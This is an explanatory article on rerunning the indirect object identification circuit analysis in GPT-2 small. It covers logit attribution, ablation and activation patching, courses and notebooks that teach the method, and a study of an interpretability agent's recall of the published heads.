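# Replications of the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

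## The task, the model and the published circuit

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task. A sentence names two people, then repeats one of the names, and the task is to supply the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the expected next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, does this well. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Interpretability in the Wild*, an account of how the model does it. The paper attributes the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Researchers call such a set of cooperating components a circuit, and the field that searches for circuits inside trained networks is called mechanistic interpretability.

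*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) counts this circuit among the earliest and best-known examples of circuit analysis and reprints its classes of attention heads. People learning interpretability often start by rerunning the analysis. Readers need some vocabulary to follow a rerun, mostly terms for the model's internals.

### Inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A common first name and the space before it usually form a single token, while a rare name may take two or three. At each position, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

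GPT-2 small has 12 layers between the tokens and the logits. Each layer has an attention part with 12 parallel heads, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that processes each position separately. The model card that Microsoft reprints lists 124 million parameters. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a software library that many replicators use, lists 80 million for the same model, presumably because that count excludes the tables that convert tokens into vectors.

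The layers communicate through the residual stream, which is a vector of 768 numbers at each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream does no processing of its own and is just the sum of the original encoding and the layers' outputs. A last normalising step and one matrix multiplication turn the final vector into logits. Because the final vector is a sum, an analyst can estimate how much any one head contributed to the score for "Mary".

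A head does two separable things. It determines how much attention each position pays to itself and to the positions before it, and it determines what information to carry over from there. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the output of a head at position i is

Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream that the head receives at position j, and A_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. The shares for each i add up to one. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies, while W_Q and W_K determine where it attends. W_Q produces a "query" at position i and W_K produces a "key" at position j, and the better the two match, the larger the share. A head that is able to copy names can therefore still copy the wrong one if it attends to the wrong position. Much of the IOI circuit serves to direct the attention of a few copying heads to the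 right name.

### The sentence and the proposed algorithm

The rest of the analysis refers to four positions in the prompt:

> When Mary (IO) and John (S1) went to the store, John (S2) gave a drink to (END)

IO is the indirect object's name, S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject's name, and END is the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, drawing the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every inserted word is one token long, so all prompts from one template line up position by position. Each template comes in two orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. The sentence above is an ABBA prompt (Mary, John, John, and then Mary as the answer). In a BABA prompt the subject comes first, as in "When John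 and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The algorithm that they proposed has three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Discard the name that occurs twice.
3. Output the one that remains.

According to the TransformerLens notebook, the second step is hard for a transformer to do at END but much easier at S2. At END, a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two Johns collects the same information as one that gives 0.6 to a single John, so counting names is hard. At S2, a head only has to find an earlier copy of the current token. One would therefore expect some heads to detect the repetition at S2 and others to carry the result to END, and the published circuit has that structure.

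Wang and colleagues also tested the algorithm with prompts designed to make it fail. They added a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated. GPT-2 small then scored S above IO in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it can't rely on repetition alone. An algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output when both are repeated, yet the model still scored IO above S in more than three quarters of those prompts.

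### Logit difference and the figures to match

The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, the logit for IO minus the logit for S at END. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels. On a BABA prompt in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk, TransformerLens prints a logit of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable, which matches the printed probabilities of 70% and 4.5%.

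On that prompt, "the" has a logit of 15.38, which ranks between the two names, and "them" and "his" are close behind. The model has to predict both whether a name comes next and which name it is. The difference between the two names' logits isolates the choice of name, which the circuit is supposed to explain.

Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which means that IO is about 35 times as probable as S. IO scored above S in 99.3% of the prompts, and its mean probability was 49%. A replication should get close to these figures on the same kind of prompts before it examines individual heads.

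The TransformerLens notebook gets 3.552 from only eight prompts, and here the closeness is partly luck. The eight values run from 1.72 to 5.77, and two of them, 1.72 and 5.28, come from the same sentence about Dan and Sid with the names swapped. With that much spread, the average could easily have been half a point higher or lower. The notebook uses every sentence twice, once with each name as the answer, which at least cancels any general bias in the model toward one name over the other.

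Accuracy percentages need more care than logit differences because they are comparable only when they use the same scoring rule. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI and treats roughly 80% as the normal level. The gap between this and the 99.3% figure probably reflects a different scoring rule rather than a failure to replicate. The 99.3% figure counts a prompt as correct whenever the model gives IO a higher probability than S, even if "the" or "them" is more likely than both. A stricter rule, requiring IO to be the most likely word in the whole vocabulary, would give a lower score on identical outputs. The mean IO probability is 49%, so other words could rank first on many prompts.

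### The seven classes of heads

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits and grouped them by where they attend and what they contribute. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero, and appears in notebooks as L9H6. The table follows the first version of the paper, from November 2022, which has 26 heads. The count is 28 in the abstract on the ICLR conference's site.

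| Class | Heads | Attention | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | From each token to the one before it | Record at the token after S1 that S1 came before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0; weaker: 0.10 | From S2 to S1 | Signal that the name at S2 has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9; weaker: 5.8, 5.9 | From S2 to the token after S1 | Give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
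| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From END to S2 | Bring the signal to END and turn the name movers away from S1 |
| Name mover heads | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | From END to IO | Copy the name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | From END to a name, mostly IO | Lower the logit of that name |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varied | Contribute much more once the name movers are gone |

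In the sentence about Mary and John, the previous token heads record at "went" that the previous word was "John". At the second "John" (S2), the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went", where the recorded name matches the current one. Both groups add their results to the residual stream at S2. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the final "to", where it changes the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary", which they copy into the prediction.

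The S-inhibition heads pass on largely positional information, so the circuit can discard "John" largely by its location in the sentence. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered prompts, which let them change the identity of the repeated name and the location of its first occurrence separately. With an unrelated name but the right location, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the location swapped, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model now favoured the subject. Inverting both name and location took it to −3.16, close to the normal value with the sign reversed.

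The table contains no MLPs because the paper limits the circuit to attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. The paper's tests of the circuit left every MLP running. MLPs do affect this task, since removing the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. One guess, from the TransformerLens notebook, is that the first MLP acts as an extension of the token encoding and would therefore matter for nearly any task.

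*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) gives some support for the labels without using IOI prompts. Its technique, MAPS, infers from a head's weights what the head would do with a given token. It classifies all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. It also finds 21 other heads that copy names, only six of which are on the list of backups. The ability to copy names is therefore fairly common in GPT-2 small, and heads such as 9.9 and 9.6 must stand out on this task largely because of where they attend.

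### Three ways to remove a head

To learn whether a head matters, an analyst replaces its output with something that carries no information about the task and measures the change. This is an ablation, or knockout, and the replacement can take several forms:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the same head gives on some other prompt.

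Replacing a head's output with zeros is the simplest choice, but it also removes the part of the output that is the same on every prompt, which later layers may depend on. Replacing the output with an average keeps that constant part and removes what varies. The result then depends on which prompts go into the average.

The Redwood team first made the mistake of averaging over IOI prompts. They found that removing the duplicate token and induction heads had little effect, although those heads were essential in their account of the circuit. The average no longer contained *which* name was repeated, but it still contained the fact that a name was repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one. They therefore switched to ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Averages over these prompts preserve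 the grammar of the sentence but contain no repetition for later heads to use.

Later tests introduced resampling. Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's authors, retested the circuit by running the parts of the model outside it on prompts from the same template, with the subject and indirect object chosen at random. Each replacement is then an output that the head produces on some sentence, while an average may not match any such output.

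### What counts as a replication

Here, a replication of this work means a rerun of the analysis on the same weights. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, offers the weight files on its *gpt2* page under the permissive MIT licence, with a public history of changes. Everyone who reruns the analysis therefore starts from the same trained network, and the same prompt gives the same logits up to rounding error. In most sciences a replicator draws a new sample, so chance alone can change the result, but here only the prompts can be new. If two people end up with different lists of heads, the cause is a choice they made differently or a bug.

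*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with different weights, and reports one active negative mover there, head 19.1. This suggests that the overall design isn't peculiar to one network. The result has no bearing on whether head 10.7 belongs in the table for GPT-2 small, which has no layer 19.

Two reruns can differ in their prompts, measure of success and form of ablation. Software can introduce smaller differences. When TransformerLens loads the model, it simplifies the weights in ways that preserve the output but change how the internals are expressed. Its notebook also places a special start-of-text token before each prompt because, according to the notebook, the model often behaves more stably with it, even though GPT-2 was not trained with the token in this role. Omitting the token slightly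 changes the experiment, even with the same weights.

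## Notebooks and courses that teach the rerun

People who want to rerun the IOI analysis can start from notebooks, exercise sets and university courses, which supply the prompts, much of the code and usually the answer. These materials differ in how much they leave to the learner, so two people who have both "done IOI" may have tested very different parts of the circuit.

### The TransformerLens demo

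The TransformerLens demo requires the least work from learners, who can run the cells without writing any code. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who created the library, wrote the notebook to show how to explore a behaviour quickly. He describes the Redwood team's methods as rigorous but involved, and says he will "skimp on rigour" to find suggestive evidence for the circuit.

The notebook includes some exercises. In one, readers add or remove spaces and capitals in a string and see how its tokens change. In a harder one, which comes before any experiment, they consider how a transformer could solve the task at all. Nanda offers two possible designs. In the first, the model gathers every earlier name at END and then deletes the repeated one. He would expect an MLP to do the deleting, because cancelling a vector precisely is hard without a nonlinear step. In the second, a head attends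 to earlier names, but a signal keeps it away from the repeated one, so it copies only "Mary".

Logit attribution can distinguish these designs. If MLPs contribute most of the answer's logit, the model is more likely using deletion. If most of it comes from heads that attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the model is probably steering attention.

This is probably the most valuable part of the opening as training, because the learner has to commit to a prediction that the next experiment could contradict. But the solution is directly below, marked as a spoiler, and Nanda concedes that he is "cheating somewhat" because he knows the answer. He also warns learners against collecting data with no hypothesis in mind, and against clinging to a hypothesis after the data contradict it. Someone who has read the spoiler already has a correct hypothesis, so they get little practice at following either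 warning.

### ARENA's exercise set 1.4.1

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an AI safety training programme with exercises in a public code repository. Its largest chapter, on interpretability, has 12 exercise sets, according to *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, a learner's post on the blog of the technology company Classmethod. Set 1.4.1 covers indirect object identification (IOI) and is in a section on circuits that also includes exercises on newer methods, as outlined in *New ARENA material*, which describes the reorganised chapters.

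*The IOI circuit & activation patching*, a lesson in the independent study guide ARENA in 12 weeks (online in July 2026), breaks the exercise set into five stages: task setup, logit attribution, activation patching, path patching and full replication.

The learner loads GPT-2 small, writes the logit difference as a function and builds pairs of prompts. A later version of the lesson, *Finding circuits in language models*, online in September 2026, makes the corrupted prompt by changing only S2, so "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to". Both runs use the same score, the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The July lesson recommends strict variable names such as clean_cache and corrupted_cache because "most bugs are swapped variables". Mixing up the two runs can reverse the sign of a result without producing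 an error message.

Logit attribution then splits the score at END among the components that write to that position. It finds heads that directly promote a name but can miss the S-inhibition heads, which act through later heads.

Activation patching can find those. The learner runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs the corrupted prompt for a baseline, and runs the corrupted prompt again with one saved activation copied in. ARENA in 12 weeks scores the result as

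recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

where m is the logit difference. If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score is −3 and the patch brings the score to 0, recovery is 0.5. The learner repeats this for every layer and position, which gives a heatmap, and then for every head. Values can fall below zero or rise above one, since a patch can do harm or overcorrect.

The two versions of the lesson differ on what such a result proves. In July the guide taught that an activation is sufficient to carry the task signal if restoring it recovers the answer, and necessary if corrupting it breaks the answer. ARENA in 12 weeks now cautions that neither experiment is a formal proof, because redundant components may compensate. The newer wording is better, especially for this circuit, because backup heads can make a name mover look dispensable even when it normally contributes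 substantially to the answer.

Path patching tests the effect of one route from a head, rather than the head's whole effect. In ordinary activation patching, every later component can respond to the copied activation. In path patching, the learner changes only what one head sends to another, such as head 8.6's contribution to the queries of head 9.9, and holds the competing routes at their original values. If the logit difference changes, that route matters on those prompts. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the name movers. It takes more code than the earlier stages because the learner has to control the input to each receiving head.

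The last stage, "Full Replication: Minimal Circuits", moves from single heads to the whole set. The learner has to show that the proposed heads can do the task with the others ablated, and that each one is needed. A bonus section covers anomalies such as the negative and backup heads.

ARENA in 12 weeks requires few of these stages. The September version requires the setup and activation patching, lets learners skip the logit attribution exercises if they run the supplied code, and has them stop before path patching. They hand in one heatmap, one result for an attention head and a short report. A learner can therefore finish the week without having tested the 26-head circuit, so a claim to have replicated IOI in ARENA could mean anything from one patching sweep to a full reconstruction.

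A matching plot could mean that someone ran the provided solutions. The ARENA exercise set has a companion solutions notebook, which *ARENA in 12 weeks* recommends when an implementation detail blocks the experiment. McDougall, in *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests that readers who don't want to do the exercises use the solutions as reference code. That is a sensible way to learn a technique, but matching plots from two people who ran the same solutions are almost no evidence about the circuit.

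### University courses and a walkthrough with the authors

Courses at Northeastern University have used the circuit both as an experiment to repeat and as an example to read about. Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, summarise the paper for a course and link a notebook in which students apply logit attribution, activation patching and attention plots to GPT-2 small. They took inspiration from Nanda's demo, so a student who works through both will largely repeat the same steps.

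Northeastern University's *Week 8* makes the paper required reading and the circuit its main case study, but students do their own experiments on puns. They first use their results from earlier weeks to predict which layers will matter. They then score attention heads with EAP-IG, an automated method that combines gradients with causal interventions, and take the five highest-scoring heads as a candidate circuit, with no table of expected heads to check it against. Next, they copy those heads' activations from a sentence with a pun into one without and check whether the model now treats the second sentence as a pun. They also discuss whether pun recognition has a compact circuit or is spread over many components.

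The same page mistakenly presents the IOI circuit as a case in which earlier heads change the name movers' keys. In the account by Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' *queries*, so a student who read only the summary would learn the wrong mechanism. A rerun could catch the mistake. The page also gives the test that would settle the question, which is to patch the route into the queries, keys and values separately and see which has the largest effect.

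Nanda also recorded a two-part video, *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, with Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, three of the paper's authors. The first part is an overview of about an hour, and in the second they read through the paper and its methods in detail. The accompanying page links to the team's notebook of key experiments and lists questions that the paper left open. Variengien's suggestions include working out what the MLPs do in this task and how the model encodes the position of the repeated name. Conmy proposes studying GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that he says performs IOI by combining MLPs. Someone who adapts the notebook to GPT-Neo can't use the published table to check the results.

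### Why this circuit, and what a known answer costs

The circuit is convenient to teach. GPT-2 small is free to download, and the required exercises in ARENA in 12 weeks fit on a T4, a modest graphics processor that learners can sometimes use through Google Colab. Because each name is a single token, learners can measure the behaviour by comparing the model's scores for the two names at END. When the tokens in different prompts line up, learners can also average a heatmap over several sentences. Nanda calls tokens "a massive headache" and advises avoiding the problem where possible during exploration.

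The published heads also help with debugging. If head 9.9 doesn't show up on standard prompts, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the code. A beginner studying an unknown circuit can't check their code this way and may spend days trying to interpret results caused by a bug.

But checking against a known answer affects how people search for errors. The July lesson in ARENA in 12 weeks gives learners the expected patching result, with heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 strongly positive and 10.7 and 11.10 strongly negative. A learner who gets a different list will probably keep looking for the error, while one who gets the expected list will probably stop, even if the code still contains an error. Such reruns will tend to agree with the paper more often than independent work would, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

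The learner also skips several decisions that make up much of the research. Someone else has found a behaviour that the model performs reliably, chosen a corrupted prompt that changes one thing, and picked a metric that isolates the choice of name. The learner never has to decide whether an unfamiliar pattern of heads amounts to a mechanism.

Teaching materials can recover some of this. The September lesson no longer lists the expected heads in its text, although it still reprints the paper's diagram of the circuit. It also requires learners to give one reason why their result might not generalise. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* go further by giving learners a small network trained on a toy task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and having them work out the algorithm from the weights. Someone else still chooses the task, but learners can't solve the puzzle by recognising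 a familiar head number.

### What learners have written up

Learners' write-ups mix explanation, new data and corrections. In *Distillation of a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2*, basil08 explains path patching clearly enough to follow, as keeping the original activations on most routes and substituting activations from ABC prompts on the route under test. basil08 then writes that critical routes should give "a large logit difference when patched", but they should give a large *change* in the logit difference, normally a fall. Anyone who took the sentence literally would pick out heads whose removal does little harm.

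Another learner, poppingtonic, built a dataset that the standard notebook can't handle without changes. In *transformer visualization*, poppingtonic rewrote Nanda's library demo to learn it, then generated several collections of IOI sentences. One has 100,000 ABBA sentences, most of them with terms longer than one token. The sentences work as English examples of the task, but their token positions no longer line up, and a name of several tokens has no single logit to compare. The learner would have to redefine the measurement before testing whether the same heads appear.

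Readers have also found mistakes in the original team's material. In the comments on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, a reader pointed out an error in a prompt designed to confuse the model, and the researchers corrected the post. In the correct version, David has a good day and Elizabeth then decides to give a bone to someone. This wording raises the probability of "Elizabeth" and lowers that of "David".

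In the same exchange, the researchers say they suspect that the circuit can differ between examples with different meanings. If the object is a bone, "a dog" is a plausible continuation, whereas a kiss makes a person's name more likely. People who write their own prompts may therefore change the circuit when they change the object.

### Using the circuit to test an AI agent

Language models have probably trained on many of these papers and tutorials, which makes it harder to use the circuit as a test of research skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines this problem using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. The agent receives 20 prompts and one component of a known circuit at a time. It can inspect attention, patch activations, project a head's output onto the vocabulary and write new prompts. After several rounds, it describes what the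 component does, and Claude then groups the components by function.

The researchers tried this on six circuits from earlier papers. For IOI, they supplied 18 heads in six classes, the published list without its eight backup heads, so the agent only had to explain the circuit, not find it. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the human descriptions. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass.

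Both systems came reasonably close to the human descriptions, and the agent did not consistently beat the single pass, although it averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. The researchers then asked Claude and GPT-5 what they knew about the IOI circuit, with no experiments to consult. For five of the classes, the answers compare with the published list as follows:

| Class | Published heads | Claude Opus 4.1 from memory | GPT-5 from memory |
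|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | All three | 9.9, 9.6 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | All four | 7.9, and wrongly 7.6 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | All three, and wrongly 1.4 and 2.2 | None |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Both | Wrongly 0.1 and 0.10 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | All four | 5.8, 6.9 |

GPT-5 correctly identified head 10.10 as a backup head, but it wrongly credited the circuit to Anthropic. It also said head 10.7 lowers the subject's logit, when the head mostly lowers the indirect object's.

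Recall was hard to see in Claude's ordinary output. Claude never said during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology. Its scores were also imperfect, so a middling score doesn't rule out memorisation.

To test whether the experimental results mattered, the researchers mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself. Both systems' accuracy on IOI dropped substantially once the shuffled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent's instructions include the layer and head number, so it could have recalled the role from memory and ignored the data. The drop is good evidence that it did not rely on memory alone. But an agent could also use the data to choose among roles it remembers, and noise would hurt that agent too, even though it had not worked out any of the roles itself.

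The scoring can also credit an agent that may not have understood how the model chooses the name. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 finds the person who is *not* acting and promotes that name after "to". Standard IOI prompts can't distinguish this from the published algorithm, because the person who acts is always the one whose name repeats. A judge that has to pick the closest human description could reasonably choose "name mover". That match would show only that the agent had recognised what the head copies.

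The human answer is not always a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 a previous token head in a version of the IOI circuit from another model, Pythia-160M. The new study checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that declined to use the label would have lost marks for a defensible judgement.

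IOI is still useful for checking that an agent's tools work, but it doesn't measure discovery well unless the test also includes circuits that can't be in the model's training data. Even those may not be enough, since Claude did not recognise a published circuit for tracking which object is in which box, yet guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one from a single example.

The researchers therefore tried a score that needs no human explanation. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, reasoning that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. A grouping scores well if its members are closer to one another than to heads in other groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published classes scored 0.21 and random groups averaged −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the single-pass groups averaged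 −0.08, although the best single-pass run scored as high as the published classes. A sensible grouping can score well even if no paper contains it, but the score doesn't assess the written explanation of what each group does.

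## Finding the heads by logit attribution and patching

A replicator who doesn't already know which heads matter has to find them among GPT-2 small's 144. The usual search starts at the logits, where a head's contribution is easiest to measure, and works back towards the names. The TransformerLens notebook is a good example to follow because its eight prompts use only four sentences, each run twice, once with each name repeated. In the first pair, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" should be completed with "Mary", and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag should be completed with "John". Every prompt has 15 tokens, counting the start-of-text token, and the names are always at the same positions.

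### Dividing up the logit difference

To turn the final residual stream at END into logits, the model normalises it and takes its dot product with a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. Those vectors make up the unembedding matrix, W_U. The final residual stream is itself a sum of the components' outputs. Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, an analyst can divide the logit difference into one amount per component. For a component c,

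contribution of c = (c_END / σ) · (W_U[IO] − W_U[S])

Here c_END is what the component writes at END, and σ is the standard deviation of the whole final vector. In this method, called direct logit attribution, a head that writes in the direction of "Mary" and away from "John" gets a positive contribution, and a head that does the opposite gets a negative one.

Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by σ, and then applies learned weights and a learned bias. When TransformerLens loads the model, it adjusts the weights so that every component's output already has a mean of zero, and it folds the learned weights into W_U. The bias adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary", but this cancels in the average over each pair of prompts. σ depends on all the components together, but the method treats it as a constant and uses its value from the actual run, which was between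 16.4 and 19.6 on these prompts.

Applied to the whole final vector, the formula gives an average of 3.552, the same as the model's own output. A replicator should check this before splitting the vector into components, because a wrong token or a missing σ would distort every head's score.

Nanda first applied the formula to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. It estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at that point. By this measure, the model can't do the task at all before layer 7. Attention layer 9 then supplies almost all of the final score, and the score falls in the layers after it. Scoring each layer's own output gives consistent results. The MLPs contribute little, and attention layers 10 and 11 lower the score.

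Head 9.9 alone contributes 2.99 of the total of 3.55, so everything else in the model adds up to less than 0.6. That remainder is small because large contributions cancel, with head 9.6 pushing strongly for IO and heads 10.7 and 11.10 pushing strongly against it. According to the notebook, head 10.7 makes the wrong name seven times more likely, a contribution of roughly −1.9.

### Checking what the name movers do

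To see how the heads produce their contributions, Nanda plotted the attention patterns of the three most positive and three most negative heads on the first prompt. Both kinds of name mover attend from END to the indirect object. This suggests that they copy the name they attend to, some with a positive sign and some with a negative one.

Attention plots are easy to overinterpret. They show where a head takes information from, but not what the information is. By the later layers, the residual stream at "Mary" can contain much more than the word "Mary", including information that earlier heads have moved there from other positions. The notebook includes no further tests, so a replicator who wants firmer evidence has to use those in the original paper.

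Wang and colleagues found that the three name movers' attention to IO averages 0.59. Over 500 samples, a name mover's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how strongly the head wrote in that name's direction, measured by a dot product. This measure leaves out the final layer norm, but they got similar correlations when they tried to approximate it.

They also computed a copy score, which tests what a head copies without depending on where it attends:

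1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's W_V and W_O matrices, as if the head gave that position all its attention.
3. Apply the final layer norm and unembedding to turn the result into logits.
4. Check whether the original name is among the five highest.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. For the negative name movers, the researchers reversed the sign of each head's output before scoring it and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. So the negative heads seem to copy names as reliably as the name movers do, but with the opposite sign.

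The copy score is strong evidence that these heads can copy names in general, since it uses their weights rather than their behaviour on one sentence. But many other heads in GPT-2 small can copy names too, so the score is weak evidence that these heads matter for IOI. The case for head 9.9 therefore requires both its copy score and its large contribution at END.

Even with more prompts, direct logit attribution cannot find the S-inhibition heads, which act through later heads, or the heads that write only at S2. To find either group, a replicator has to intervene in the model's computation.

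### Patching between paired prompts

Activation patching copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, and using closely matched prompts for the two runs filters out much irrelevant activity. Besides choosing between the names, GPT-2 small has to recognise that the text is English, that a name is likely to come next, and much else. *How to think about activation patching* points out that most of the circuits involved would fire in the same way whichever name the sentence repeats. Patching their activations therefore has little effect, so the effects that patching does show mostly concern the choice of name.

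Nanda made his corrupted set by swapping the two prompts in each pair and keeping the original answers. The clean average is 3.55. The corrupted average is −3.55 because it comes from the same eight prompts with the signs reversed, so it is not a separate measurement. The notebook's normalised score is the share of the gap between the two averages that a patch recovers. ARENA in 12 weeks uses the same measure.

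Suppose a patch raises the average logit difference from −3.55 to −1.42. The score is (−1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 2.13 / 7.10 = 0.30. The patch has recovered 30% of the gap, but the model still makes the wrong name about four times as probable as the right one. With these symmetrical prompts, the model prefers the right name on average only when the patch scores above 0.5.

### Following the signal from S2 to END

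The notebook first patches the residual stream at one position and the start of one layer at a time. With 12 layers and 15 positions, this takes 180 runs of the eight-prompt batch. In the early layers, patching S2 recovers nearly all of the clean performance, and patching any other position does almost nothing. The effect moves to END at layers 7 and 8, and after that patching END recovers nearly all of it.

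Some of this result follows from the choice of prompts. The paired prompts differ only at S2, so patching S2 before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one and must score 1. GPT-2 attends only backwards, so the activations at IO and S1, which come before S2, are identical in the two runs, and patching them must score 0 at every layer. The informative part of the plot is the signal's move from S2 to END. This could have happened at any layer, or through the words in between, but the plot shows a fairly abrupt transfer at layers 7 and 8.

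This also fits the logit attribution. Information about which name is repeated reaches END a little before attention layer 9, where the right answer gets most of its logit. Something in layers 7 and 8 must carry that information to END without directly raising the logit of "Mary" much.

Nanda then patched the output of each attention layer and each MLP separately. The early attention layers matter at S2 and the later ones at END. Layers 7 and 8 have a clear effect, although they contribute little to the logits directly. Only the first MLP has a large effect, at S2. Since S2 is the only position where the token differs, this fits Nanda's guess that the first MLP mainly extends the token encoding.

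### Patching whole heads, values and attention patterns

The next experiment patches one head at a time, across all positions, which takes another 144 runs. Besides the late heads from the logit attribution, two new groups matter. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are in the middle layers, and heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 are earlier. The notebook's later summary adds 7.3 to the middle group.

A head can score high because it attends to a different place in the clean run or because it collects different information from the same place. The notebook tests these possibilities separately. Patching a head's *values* gives it the clean run's information but keeps the corrupted run's attention pattern. Patching its *attention pattern* does the reverse. Nanda found that the two effects add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole output.

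The groups differ sharply:

| Heads | Patching values | Patching attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Early: 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Little effect | Large effect |
| Middle: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Large effect | Little effect |
| Late: 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | Little effect | Large effect |

The middle heads attend from END to S2 in both runs, but the information at S2 differs between the runs. The values at the first "John" and the first "Mary" are the same in both runs because both words come before S2, so head 9.9 can change its output only by changing where it attends. The same is true of the early heads, which also read from positions before S2.

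Nanda used these results to infer the outline of the published circuit, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. He did so with fairly generic methods and fewer than a thousand runs of a small batch, which is impressive, although he knew what he was looking for.

Even the heads that score well here can seldom change the answer alone. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) transplanted the activity of heads from a donor prompt into another IOI prompt and counted how often GPT-2 small then preferred the donor's answer. No single head achieved this in more than 7.3% of cases and no pair in more than 46.6%, but a set of three reached 90%. This doesn't show that the circuit consists of only three heads, because the other heads keep running normally and the transplanted ones may depend on them. A replicator who patches one head at a time and counts only flipped answers will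 find almost nothing, so the search needs a graded measure such as the normalised score.

### The early heads and a slip in the notebook

Surprisingly, attention plots showed that the early heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. Induction heads normally predict that whatever followed the earlier copy of a token will follow it again, but in the IOI sentence the word after the first "John" is not a useful prediction. Nanda guesses that the model already had induction heads for other purposes and could reuse them to detect repetition because they only activate on repeated tokens.

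The notebook tests this label without IOI prompts. It generates 100 random tokens, repeats the sequence, and measures each head's average attention from the second copy of a token to the first copy, the token after the first copy, and the token immediately before the current one. High averages mark duplicate token heads, induction heads and previous token heads, respectively. The random sequence has no grammar or meaning, so a head with a high average is responding to the repetition or to position.

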